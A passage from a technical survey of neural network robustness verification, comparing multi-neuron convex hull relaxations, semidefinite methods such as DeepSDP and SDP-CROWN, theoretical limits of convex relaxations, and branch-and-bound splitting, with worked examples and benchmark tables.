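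Larger groups capture more of the dependence between neurons, but the computation per group rises steeply. Going from three neurons to five raises the number of octahedral constraints from 26 to 242 and the number of pieces from 8 to 32. The worst-case time of PRIMA's hull routine grows with the fourth power of the number of input constraints, so the extra constraints alone could make each hull thousands of times slower to compute. Müller and colleagues found that many groups of three worked better than fewer, larger groups.

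The third drawback is having to solve a linear program with these constraints. A backward pass can choose between a lower and an upper line for each neuron by looking at the sign of one coefficient. An inequality that involves three outputs can't be handled this way, so PRIMA passes everything to a general solver. The solver runs on CPUs, while bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs. Once the hulls could be computed quickly, Müller and colleagues identified this solver as the main bottleneck.

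Fewer constraints help here too. On 100 images with the five-layer ReLU network, PRIMA's approximate hulls produced a quarter as many constraints as exact hulls. Total running time fell by a factor of eight, and the number of certified images stayed the same. Some later verifiers avoid the general solver by adding joint constraints to bound propagation as cutting planes. The section on splitting covers this approach.

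### WraAct: faster and tighter hulls

*Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) introduces WraAct, which reduces the computation needed for each group. WraAct builds on a method for ReLU from *ReLU Hull Approximation* (2024). ReLU's linear pieces form the lower faces of the hull, and each upper face meets a lower face along an edge. An edge and one point outside it determine a plane, so the method can construct the upper faces directly from the edges and corners of the lower ones, without a general hull algorithm.

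A curved function has no linear pieces to reuse, so WraAct bounds it with functions that have two linear pieces and encloses those instead, which is much like the problem for ReLU. For tanh on [−1, 1], for example, the minimum of 0.816y + 0.055 and 0.420y + 0.342 is an upper bound across the whole interval, apart from rounding.

In the published tests on common functions, including sigmoid, tanh and max pooling, WraAct was on average 400 times faster and 150 times more precise than PRIMA's hull routine, with half as many constraints. It can process groups of eight inputs in 10 seconds, while the ReLU method is efficient only up to about four.

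The gain in certified images is much smaller than the gain in precision. A hull can have far less volume and still exclude few of the points that determine the final bound. Ma and colleagues report that, on a benchmark of 100 images, WraAct certified more than 40 while separate relaxations certified fewer than 10, and that WraAct certified up to 20 more than PRIMA. The largest networks were ResNets with 22,000 neurons, and verifying one image on them took less than a minute.

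*Support Triangle Machine* (2025) lifts existing single-neuron approximations into multi-neuron ones instead of constructing a joint hull from scratch. This could make it easier to benefit from earlier work on good bounding lines for individual neurons.

### Joint constraints for only a few neurons

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) reduces the number of groups instead. Its method relaxes almost the whole network neuron by neuron and adds joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time.

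To choose which neurons to relax together, the method adapts a rule that verifiers use to decide which neuron's interval to split. The rule scores each neuron by estimating how splitting it would change the bounds on the network's output. The method finds the layer with the highest total score and takes its highest-scoring neurons. The reasoning is that if a neuron is worth splitting, its separate relaxation is too loose.

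The joint constraints limit sums and differences of the selected neurons' relaxation errors, with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. For d neurons, there are 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 coefficient patterns that involve at least two neurons. This gives 4 patterns for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, which is why the method uses at most three neurons at a time.

For each pattern, a gradient search looks for the tightest valid offset. As in α-CROWN, every step gives a sound bound. The method then splits the selected neurons' intervals, computes an offset for each combination of pieces and keeps the loosest, which is valid for all of them. Linear programs use the resulting constraints to tighten the bounds of other neurons. The procedure can repeat up to 10 times.

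Shmuel and Katz added joint relaxation of neurons to Marabou, a complete verifier, as a first step before splitting begins. They tested it on 344 questions about six MNIST networks with 280 to 800 hidden neurons, with a limit of 235 minutes per question. The original Marabou, which uses DeepPoly's bounds, solved 202 questions. The version with partial joint constraints solved 301. The version with joint constraints for nearly all neurons solved only 94, because computing the constraints took too long.

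About two thirds of the improvement over the original comes from a single network with eight layers of LeakyReLU neurons, where the count rose from 33 to 98. Adding joint constraints everywhere sometimes worked better. On a network with ReLU, multiplication and softmax (which turns scores into probabilities), this approach solved all 36 questions, compared with 29 for the partial method, but it took 6,485 seconds per solved question instead of 54.

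Sigmoid was the only S-shaped activation in the tests. On a network that mixes three sigmoid layers with LeakyReLU and ReLU layers, the partial method solved 27 of 36 questions, while the original Marabou solved 18. All 36 concern the same handwritten digit, at four radii. Shmuel and Katz did not test tanh or GELU and left a comparison with PRIMA to future work.

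## Do semidefinite relaxations give tighter bounds at an acceptable cost?

Semidefinite relaxations can be much tighter than linear ones, but general solvers can handle them only for small networks. A semidefinite relaxation uses the products of pairs of values in the network, so it can link all the neurons at once, whereas the joint hulls of the previous section link a few at a time. Recent methods keep part of this tightness with about as much computation as linear bound propagation, but so far only for ReLU.

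### Replacing products with a matrix

Three constraints describe a ReLU with input y and output z exactly:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z(z − y) = 0.

The equation makes z equal to either 0 or y, and the inequalities require it to be the larger of the two. Pre-activation bounds can also be written as a quadratic constraint, (y − l)(y − u) ≤ 0.

The products z², yz and y² make the problem nonconvex. We can replace them with entries of the matrix P = vvᵀ, where v is a vector containing the number 1 and all the network's values. P contains the product of every pair of entries in v, so each quadratic constraint is linear in the entries of P. For example, ReLU's equation makes the entry for z² equal to the entry for yz.

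A matrix of this form is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) and has rank 1 (all its rows are multiples of one row). Only the rank condition is nonconvex, and dropping it leaves a semidefinite program whose minimum is a sound lower bound on the margin. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang introduced this relaxation for multi-layer ReLU networks in 2018.

For a single ReLU with input y in [−1, 1] and output z, the semidefinite relaxation gives the usual triangle. With w = z − y/2, the ReLU's equation becomes w² = y²/4. In the relaxation, the entry for w² is a quarter of the entry for y², which is at most 1. Each entry only has to be at least the true square, so w² ≤ 1/4 and |w| ≤ 1/2. This gives z ≤ (y + 1)/2, the triangle's upper side.

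Semidefinite relaxations give a tighter bound when several neurons share a constraint. Suppose two ReLUs have inputs with y₁² + y₂² ≤ 1. Their outputs z₁ and z₂ add up to at most 1.414, at y₁ = y₂ = 0.707. Applying the triangle relaxation to each neuron separately gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 1, which can reach 1.707. In the semidefinite relaxation, the input constraint implies w₁² + w₂² ≤ 1/4, where wᵢ = zᵢ − yᵢ/2. The sum w₁ + w₂ is then at most 0.707 instead of 1, so the bound on z₁ + z₂ is 1.414, which equals the true maximum.

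Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, measured the gain on random ReLU networks with 10 inputs, each of which could change by 0.2. Their method, DeepSDP, gave these average upper bounds on the output over 100 networks of each depth:

| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Linear program | DeepSDP time |
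|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.81 | 0.8 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 7.62 | 8 s |
| 3 | not computed | 11.08 | 50.60 | 34 s |
| 4 | not computed | 47.74 | 368.65 | 79 s |
| 5 | not computed | 218.8 | 3,004.9 | 165 s |

At five layers, the linear program's bound is 14 times as large as DeepSDP's. Both bounds grow quickly with depth. Without exact values, it is unclear how loose DeepSDP's bound is beyond two layers.

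### Enclosing tanh and GELU

ReLU has an exact quadratic description because its graph consists of pieces of two straight lines, and one quadratic equation can describe two lines. No piece of tanh or GELU satisfies a polynomial equation of any degree, because neither function is algebraic. A semidefinite relaxation therefore has to replace each of these functions with a region that contains its graph before dropping the rank condition, and this replacement adds a second source of looseness.

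A common enclosure is a sector, the region between two lines through the origin:

(z − αy)(z − βy) ≤ 0.

For tanh on an interval that straddles 0, Fazlyab and colleagues set β = 1 and take α as the smaller of tanh(l)/l and tanh(u)/u. On [−1, 1] this gives

(z − 0.762y)(z − y) ≤ 0.

The sector is exact at y = 0 but allows any z from 0.762 to 1 at y = 1. Dropping the rank condition loosens it further, to |z − 0.881y| ≤ 0.119, by the same calculation as for ReLU. This strip has an area of 0.48, while the region between CROWN's two lines has an area of 0.22. For one neuron, this sector constraint is therefore looser than ordinary linear bounds.

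GELU's sector is easy to find because GELU(y)/y is Φ(y), which increases with y, so the sector's two lines have slopes Φ(l) and Φ(u). On [−1, 1] the relaxed sector is |z − 0.5y| ≤ 0.341. Its upper side is GELU's chord, which is the best possible upper bound. Its lower side is loose, since it is −0.341 at y = 0, where GELU is 0. A verifier would therefore need to add tangents as linear constraints.

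Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, describe two ways to tighten such enclosures. The first uses two overlapping sectors for tanh when the interval is wide. The second uses higher-degree polynomial constraints, which also lead to a semidefinite program, but a larger one. They study neural controllers, which can be tiny. One of theirs has two layers of two neurons.

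Slope constraints link two neurons that have the same activation function. If the function's slope always lies between α and β, then

(z₁ − z₂ − α(y₁ − y₂))(z₁ − z₂ − β(y₁ − y₂)) ≤ 0.

In the running example, the margin is tanh(y₁) − tanh(y₂), where y₁ = x + 0.5 and y₂ = x, so y₁ − y₂ is always 0.5. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1.5, where the slope of tanh is at least 0.181, so the margin is at least 0.5 × 0.181 ≈ 0.090. This single slope constraint almost matches 0.094, the best bound from separate convex hulls.

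A network with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs of neurons. In tests by Fazlyab and colleagues, pairs within a layer did not tighten the bounds, while pairs in different layers helped considerably. Most pairs were redundant, but the researchers had no method for identifying the useful ones in advance. DeepSDP accepts tanh and sigmoid, but all its published experiments used ReLU, so the results don't show how well these enclosures work on trained networks with curved activations.

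### The cost of the matrix

A network with n values needs a matrix with (n + 1)² entries. For one ImageNet image, the 150,528 input values alone would require 22.7 billion entries, or about 91 gigabytes at four bytes each.

Solving the program takes far more time and memory than storing the matrix. The running time of standard interior-point solvers grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons, and their memory use with the fourth, according to *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020). Doubling the number of neurons would multiply the time by 64 and the memory by 16.

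Dathathri and colleagues avoided storing the matrix by working with the dual problem, which has one multiplier per constraint. Any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound, so a gradient search can improve the multipliers and stop at any time. The bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a large matrix. An iterative method can estimate this eigenvalue using only matrix-vector products, each of which takes a few forward and backward passes through the network. Memory grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

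On a convolutional MNIST network trained to resist attacks, the semidefinite relaxation certified 88% of images at a radius of 0.1, compared with 1% for linear relaxations. On CIFAR-10, with the same architecture and a radius of 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 6% to 40%. The radius is the maximum change allowed to any pixel, and neither network was trained specifically to be certifiable.

Other researchers reduced the computation by using the network's sparsity. In a chain of layers, the basic constraints multiply only values from the same layer or neighbouring layers, so most entries of P never appear in them. Chordal decomposition replaces the large matrix with smaller overlapping ones, one for each pair of neighbouring layers, without loosening the relaxation. LayerSDP (Batten et al., 2021) uses this layered structure.

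Depth causes a separate numerical problem. Interior-point solvers rely on points that strictly satisfy all the inequalities, and such points tend to disappear as layers are added. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) tested LayerSDP, which solved every problem with up to six layers, 82% with eight, 2% with ten and none with twelve. The best of five proposed remedies solved all the problems.

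Even with better solvers and graphics processors, semidefinite verifiers remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons, according to Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*.

### SDP-CROWN: one extra parameter per layer

SDP-CROWN uses a semidefinite program to derive a formula for the linear bound on a single layer, and inserts this formula into α-CROWN's backward pass. It never solves a semidefinite program for the whole network.

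The method is for input regions that are Euclidean balls. α-CROWN encloses the ball in a box to draw its lines, and in n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The lines therefore have to be valid at many points outside the ball.

Suppose the inputs y to a layer lie within ρ of a centre ŷ, and the backward pass needs a lower bound on c·ReLU(y). α-CROWN supplies the slopes g, and SDP-CROWN looks for a better offset h such that

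c·ReLU(y) ≥ g·y + h for every y in the ball.

Chiu and colleagues derive h from the dual of a semidefinite program, but there is a shorter route to the same formula. For any λ > 0, the term (λ/2)(‖y − ŷ‖² − ρ²) is at most 0 inside the ball. Adding it to c·ReLU(y) − g·y can only lower the result, so a valid offset is

h = −λρ²/2 + the sum over i of the minimum over yᵢ of [cᵢReLU(yᵢ) − gᵢyᵢ + (λ/2)(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²].

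The neurons now separate, although λ still reflects the limit on their combined distance from the centre. Each half of the ReLU gives a parabola, whose minimum has a simple formula. The result is

h = −½(λ(ρ² − ‖ŷ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ), where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λŷᵢ, gᵢ + λŷᵢ, 0).

Every positive λ gives a sound bound, so the gradient search can tune λ together with α-CROWN's slopes. Each layer needs only one λ, whereas a full semidefinite program has about n² unknowns for a layer of n neurons.

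In the earlier example with two ReLUs, c = (−1, −1), g = (−½, −½), ŷ = 0 and ρ = 1. The offset is −½(λ + 1/(2λ)). Its maximum is −0.707, at λ ≈ 0.707, compared with −1 for α-CROWN.

For a ball centred at zero, α-CROWN's offset is −ρ times the sum of the absolute values of g's negative entries, while SDP-CROWN's is −ρ times the Euclidean norm of those entries. SDP-CROWN's offset is smaller in magnitude by a factor between 1 and √n, and the factor reaches √n when all n entries are negative and equal. With 100 neurons, the offset is up to 10 times tighter.

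Chiu and colleagues prove this only for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero. In their experiments, the offsets are also tighter for other centres and deeper networks. The factor applies to the offset, so the certified radius is not necessarily √n times as large.

Each deeper layer needs its own ball. To get its radius, SDP-CROWN multiplies the previous layer's radius by the weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so it doesn't increase the radius.

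### How many images does SDP-CROWN certify?

The tests used 200 images per network. The neuron counts in the table include inputs and outputs. "Lipschitz product" is a simple certificate that multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers to bound how far the output can move.

| Network | Neurons | Euclidean radius | Attack upper bound | α-CROWN | Lipschitz product | SDP-CROWN | SDP-CROWN, time per image |
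|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 994 | 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% | 29% | 32.5% | 2.5 s |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 5,598 | 0.3 | 84.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 12 s |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84% | 0% | 77% | 79.5% | 88 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 9,326 | 24/255 | 55.5% | 7.5% | 39% | 49% | 12 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5% | 0% | 33% | 49.5% | 16 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 5,650 | 24/255 | 47% | 24.5% | 36.5% | 42.5% | 10 s |
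| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 7,934 | 24/255 | 52.5% | 6% | 33% | 43.5% | 9 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 9,838 | 24/255 | 50.5% | 22.5% | 39.5% | 46% | 25 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 63.5% | 73 s |

On every network except the MNIST MLP, SDP-CROWN certified more images than all the other methods tested, including verifiers that split the problem into cases. On the MLP, a full semidefinite relaxation certified 53% of images, close to the upper bound found by attacks, but took 0.3 hours per image. The full relaxation was feasible only on this network, and this single direct comparison suggests that SDP-CROWN gives up much of the full relaxation's tightness for speed.

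Chiu and colleagues had also retrained all nine networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit change in the input. This suits the simple Lipschitz bound, which multiplies spectral norms and already certified most of the images that SDP-CROWN did. Semidefinite programs can also tighten Lipschitz bounds, a separate kind of certificate that a later section covers.

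The Euclidean radii allow only small changes to each value when every value in the image changes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step moves it 55/255 in Euclidean distance, so a certificate at 24/255 covers an equal change to every value only if that change is less than half a step. If the region is instead a box defined by the largest pixel change, SDP-CROWN's ball would not help at the input, because a ball that contains the whole box excludes none of its points.

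### Networks without a small Lipschitz constant

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* extends SDP-CROWN to networks trained without a limit on their Lipschitz constant. A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which may be very narrow in some directions. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid, and so overestimates its width in the narrow directions. The new method keeps the tilted shape and tunes the slopes g freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN.

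Keeping the tilted shape requires a large, dense matrix to be positive semidefinite. The method instead requires each diagonal entry to be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, which is a stricter condition but easier to compute. Tunable weights make it less restrictive. For convolutional layers, most entries are zero, which a graphics processor can exploit.

The five test networks had Lipschitz products between 325 and 1,132, compared with at most about 5 for the retrained networks. The table gives certified accuracy on them:

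| Network | Euclidean radius | Attack upper bound | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.15 | 98% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 98.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8/255 | 75.5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

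Without splitting, the new method took 4 to 25 seconds per image on small networks with at most about 6,200 hidden neurons. The theory also covers regions defined by the largest pixel change, but the experiments tested only regions defined by Euclidean distance.

### Which steps need ReLU?

Most of SDP-CROWN would work with other activation functions. The backward pass can use any sound linear bound, and the argument with λ does not depend on the activation's shape. Tanh and sigmoid do not enlarge the balls, because the slopes of these functions never exceed 1. GELU's slope reaches about 1.13, so the radius would have to grow by up to that factor at each layer.

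The minimisation for each neuron is the step that needs ReLU. With tanh or GELU, the expression in brackets is no longer made of two parabolas, and its minimum has no simple formula. A verifier would need a sound lower bound on that minimum for every neuron at every tuning step. SLiR's piecewise linear enclosures might provide one, since each linear piece would again give a parabola. Neither SDP-CROWN nor its successor does this.

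How much an extension would tighten the bound probably depends on the activation function. If the two neurons in the earlier example used tanh, it would not tighten the bound at all, because tuned tangents already give the exact maximum of 1.218.

GELU looks more promising. GELU(y) never exceeds y/2 + 0.4y², so if the inputs of 100 GELU neurons lie in a ball of radius 1 around zero, the sum of their outputs exceeds half the sum of their inputs by at most 0.4. Bounding each neuron separately with a chord on [−1, 1] would allow an excess of 34. For ReLU, the corresponding figures are 5 and 50. However, a ball centred at zero is the most favourable case, and a trained network's pre-activations are rarely centred there.

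## Is there a limit that no convex relaxation can pass?

Any convex relaxation that links only part of a network's depth at a time can have arbitrarily large error on some networks, even with unlimited computing time. Researchers first found a narrower limit, for relaxations that treat each neuron separately.

### The single-neuron barrier

No method that treats neurons separately can give a tighter bound than one that uses every activation's exact convex hull. Salman and colleagues measured how tight that bound is for ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Solving the relaxed problems to optimality took more than 22 CPU-years.

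The certified radii were only slightly larger than those from an earlier fast method by Wong and Kolter. The smallest radius at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radius. Weak attacks could explain part of that difference, but there was also a large gap between the certified results and an exact solver's answers. Most of the looseness therefore came from relaxing the neurons separately, rather than from solving the relaxed problem approximately.

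Salman and colleagues also ruled out one way around this barrier. A verifier can keep the original equations z = σ(y) and attach a multiplier to each one, which gives a valid bound without relaxing σ. They proved that the best such bound equals the one from separate convex hulls. The proof covers sigmoid and tanh as well as ReLU, but the experiments used only ReLU.

Joint relaxations can pass the barrier. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), Tjandraatmadja and colleagues report that relaxing each neuron together with all its inputs let even a fast algorithm surpass the best possible single-neuron bound.

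### The maximum of two numbers

Many different networks can compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proved that even for the maximum of two inputs, no choice of network avoids the barrier.

One ReLU is enough to compute it:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x and y are both between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2. This bounds the output by (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. A more symmetric network, (x + y)/2 + ReLU(x − y)/2 + ReLU(y − x)/2, gives the same bound of 1.5.

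Baader and colleagues proved that for every finite ReLU network that computes this function, separate triangles give an inexact bound on at least one box of inputs. The bound can still be exact on a particular box. For example, an extra ReLU can cap the output at 1, which corrects the bound above. But if both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, the capped network still gets an upper bound of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

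A joint relaxation of the ReLU and its inputs gives exact bounds. On the unit square, it includes the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, so the output is at most 1. A network can compute the maximum of more inputs in steps, as in max(max(x₁, x₂), x₃), and the joint relaxation stays exact at each step.

The impossibility result applies only to networks that compute the maximum exactly. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function with interval bounds correct to within that tolerance. Later work extended this to other activation functions. Every continuous function therefore has an approximating network that is easy to bound, but a verifier has to work with the network it is given.

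### A false point that later layers cannot remove

Joint relaxations have their own limit. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved this first for layerwise relaxations, in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (ICLR 2026). These relaxations may link any number of neurons, but each constraint involves only two neighbouring layers. The tightest layerwise relaxation uses the exact convex hull of each whole layer's inputs and outputs.

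Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

- u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value.

1. If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. Otherwise at least one of them is 0. In both cases the output is at least 1, and it equals 1 at u = (1, 0), so the true minimum is 1.
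2. The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both of these points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), which no input produces.
3. At u = (1, 1) the output would be 0. Every layerwise convex relaxation therefore returns a lower bound of at most 0.

The constraints on later layers cannot exclude the false point (1, 1). The relaxation of these layers must be valid for every value of u that the first layer's relaxation allows, including (1, 1). It must therefore allow the values that the later layers would compute from (1, 1), which lead to an output of 0. No constraint links the later layers directly to the input, so the relaxation as a whole allows this output.

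The false point loosens the bound because a nonlinear layer follows it. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, so if the network ended with a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂, the bound would be exact. This is why the joint hull of the two neurons in the earlier tanh example gives the true minimum of 0.144.

### How large the error can be

Multiplying the example's last weights by 1,000 raises the true minimum to 1,000, while the relaxed bound is still at most 0. Mao and colleagues use this scaling to push the error above any chosen threshold. Scaling also widens the network's whole output range, so they prove a second version of the result that compares the relaxed range with the true one.

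A network with one input x between −1 and 1 shows how the relative error can grow. Let u₁ = ReLU(x) and u₂ = ReLU(1 − x). As x rises, (u₁, u₂) moves along a bent path from (0, 2) to (0, 1) and then to (1, 0). The path's convex hull is the triangle with those corners. The product u₁(u₁ + u₂ − 1) is 0 everywhere on the path but 0.25 at (0.5, 1), which lies in the triangle.

A ReLU network can approximate 1,000 times this product to within 0.5 over the whole triangle. Its output on actual inputs stays between −0.5 and 0.5, but every layerwise relaxation gives an upper bound of at least 249.5. Increasing the multiple beyond 1,000 can make the ratio between the two ranges arbitrarily large.

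### Relaxations that span many layers

A relaxation can also take the joint hull of several consecutive layers. If it spans every layer of the network, its bounds are exact, because it uses the convex hull of the network's inputs and outputs. Mao and colleagues asked whether spanning a fixed fraction of the depth, such as 90%, would be enough for exact bounds.

They inserted dummy layers, which pass their values on unchanged, to prove that no fraction below 100% is enough. A ReLU network can have such layers after computing u, because u₁ and u₂ are never negative and ReLU doesn't change nonnegative values.

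Mao and colleagues count each weighted sum and each set of ReLUs as a separate layer. The example then has two layers before the false point and three after it. Adding 55 dummy layers in between gives 60 layers, and 90% of 60 is 54. No block of 54 consecutive layers can include layers from both original parts, so no constraint links the values before u with those after it. By the earlier argument, the bound is still at most 0. A larger fraction requires more dummy layers.

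A verifier could recognise and delete layers like these before it starts. The result therefore concerns what a relaxation can guarantee for every network as written, and doesn't suggest that ordinary deep networks contain such barriers.

### From ReLU to tanh and GELU

The proof extends to every non-polynomial activation function, including tanh, sigmoid, GELU and SiLU. It relies on the universal approximation theorem, under which networks with such an activation can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired.

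The first part of the network needs only the two tanh neurons of the running example, z₁ = tanh(x + 0.5) and z₂ = tanh(x). Their outputs trace a curve, and the midpoint of its endpoints is about (0.22, 0). This midpoint lies in the curve's convex hull but is at least 0.18 away from every point on the curve.

The second part uses the distance from (z₁, z₂) to that midpoint, which is at least 0.18 on the curve and 0 at the midpoint. By universal approximation, some tanh network computes a large multiple of this distance with a small error. The true minimum of the combined network is then large, while any layerwise relaxation returns a lower bound close to 0.

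Tanh layers cannot pass values on exactly, so the dummy layers are also approximations. Mao and colleagues make each one more accurate than the last, so the total error stays below a fixed limit however many they add.

### What the theorem implies for real networks

They call the result a universal convex barrier. For any fixed relaxation of this kind, any non-polynomial activation function, any input region bounded by flat faces and any error threshold, there is a network on which the relaxation's error exceeds the threshold. A verifier based only on such a relaxation is therefore incomplete.

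In this statement, the bad network depends on the relaxation. No single network is bad for every relaxation, because a relaxation that spans a network's full depth is exact for that network.

The theorem also doesn't imply that trained networks are among the bad cases. Its networks are built so that the output is lowest at a point that no input can reach, and there is no obvious reason why training would produce this. The looseness of relaxations on trained networks varies and has to be measured by experiment. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, analysed the effect of a network's weights, layer sizes and depth on linear relaxations and concluded that tightness can depend heavily on them. On one retrained MNIST network in the previous section, SDP-CROWN came close to the attack upper bound, so the barrier evidently had little effect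 there.

The proof concerns constraints on the neurons' values. It does not directly cover semidefinite relaxations, which also constrain products of those values and can use one matrix for the whole network. Semidefinite relaxations are not exact either, as the earlier comparison of DeepSDP's bounds with exact maxima showed.

### Rewriting the network or splitting the region

Mao and colleagues also give two positive results, both only for ReLU networks. The first is that any network has, for any input region, an equivalent network on which the tightest layerwise relaxation gives exact bounds. They build it by giving every hidden layer extra neurons that carry a copy of the input.

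The statement is true, but copying the input is not enough to prove it. In the paper's example, the input (−1, 0) paired with the false point u = (1, 1) is the average of two real pairs: (−1, −1) with (2, 0), and (−1, 1) with (0, 2). The relaxation therefore still allows the false point, so the bound remains at most 0.

A simpler rewriting does work. If f is the network's output and its true minimum and maximum are m and M, then

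M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(f − m))

equals f on the whole region, and even interval arithmetic gives its exact range. But this requires knowing m and M in advance, so it is no help in finding them. The maximum function is better evidence that joint relaxations can do more, because the joint relaxation bounds a simple network for it exactly on every box, which no single-neuron relaxation can do for any network.

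The second result is that if the input region is split into convex pieces, and every layer maps each piece to a convex set with flat faces, then the tightest layerwise relaxation is exact on each piece, because the hulls add no false points. A ReLU network always has such a partition because it is linear wherever no ReLU switches between active and inactive.

Three pieces are enough to get the exact lower bound in the example:

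- Where the second neuron's weighted sum is at most 0, u₂ = 0, so |u₂ − 1| = 1 and the output is at least 1.
- Where the first neuron's sum is at most 0 and the second's is positive, |u₁ − 1| = 1 and the output is again at least 1.
- Where both sums are positive, u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, so the output is 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1.

The number of pieces depends on the relaxation. For the maximum of d inputs, Mao and colleagues show that splitting with DeepPoly's separate lines needs 2^(d−1) pieces to be exact, which is 524,288 for 20 inputs. The joint relaxation needs only one. With interval arithmetic, splitting the region more finely reduces the error on this function but never removes it. For example, on a piece where both inputs run from 0.99 to 1, interval arithmetic bounds y + ReLU(x − y) by 1.01.

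Curved activations have this problem even with the tightest layerwise relaxation. The curve traced by the two tanh neurons is not straight on any interval, so the convex hull of every piece contains points that are not on the curve. Splitting the curve into finitely many pieces can make the error as small as desired but cannot guarantee an exact answer.

### Computational hardness is a separate limit

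The universal barrier holds even if the verifier has unlimited time to compute the hull of each layer. Computational hardness is a separate limit on what a verifier can do in a given time, whatever method it uses. For example, the relaxation that spans the whole network has no barrier, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that computing it is no easier than the original verification problem.

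Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete (see the first section). If P equalled NP, a fast exact verifier would exist, but the universal barrier would still hold for the relaxations it covers.

NP-completeness doesn't determine how much time the hardest cases need. To get more specific lower bounds, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is satisfied, where each clause has three terms. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant.

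OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Running-time lower bounds that assumed it, for network verification or any other problem, are therefore no longer supported. They may still be true, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

Verification is still NP-complete despite the refutation, which is unlikely to make verifiers faster. The algorithm applies to 3-SAT and its variants with longer clauses, but Fortnow explains that it gives nothing new for problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*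 (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat the search method that practical 3-SAT solvers already use.

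## Can splitting the problem make up for loose relaxations?

Splitting a problem into smaller ranges tightens every relaxation it affects, because a verifier can draw tighter lines over a shorter interval. On some small networks with curved activations, splitting more than doubles the number of certified images, but the gain is smaller on wider networks.

The standard procedure is branch and bound. A verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound is negative, the verifier splits the problem into two subproblems that together cover every case and bounds each one. It discards the subproblems with positive bounds and splits the rest again. When none are left, the property is proved.

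The verifier can split either the input region or the pre-activation interval of a neuron. Input splitting suits neural controllers, which often have only a few inputs. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of input boxes at once on a GPU. Halving the range of every input value of an ImageNet image just once would give 2^150,528 boxes, so image verifiers usually split neurons instead.

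### What one split does to ReLU and to tanh

Splitting at 0 makes a ReLU exact but leaves a gap around tanh (see the first section). On [−1, 1], this split only reduces the area between the best lines for tanh from 0.22 to 0.16. Halving both pieces reduces the area to 0.037, and each further round of halving divides it by about four.

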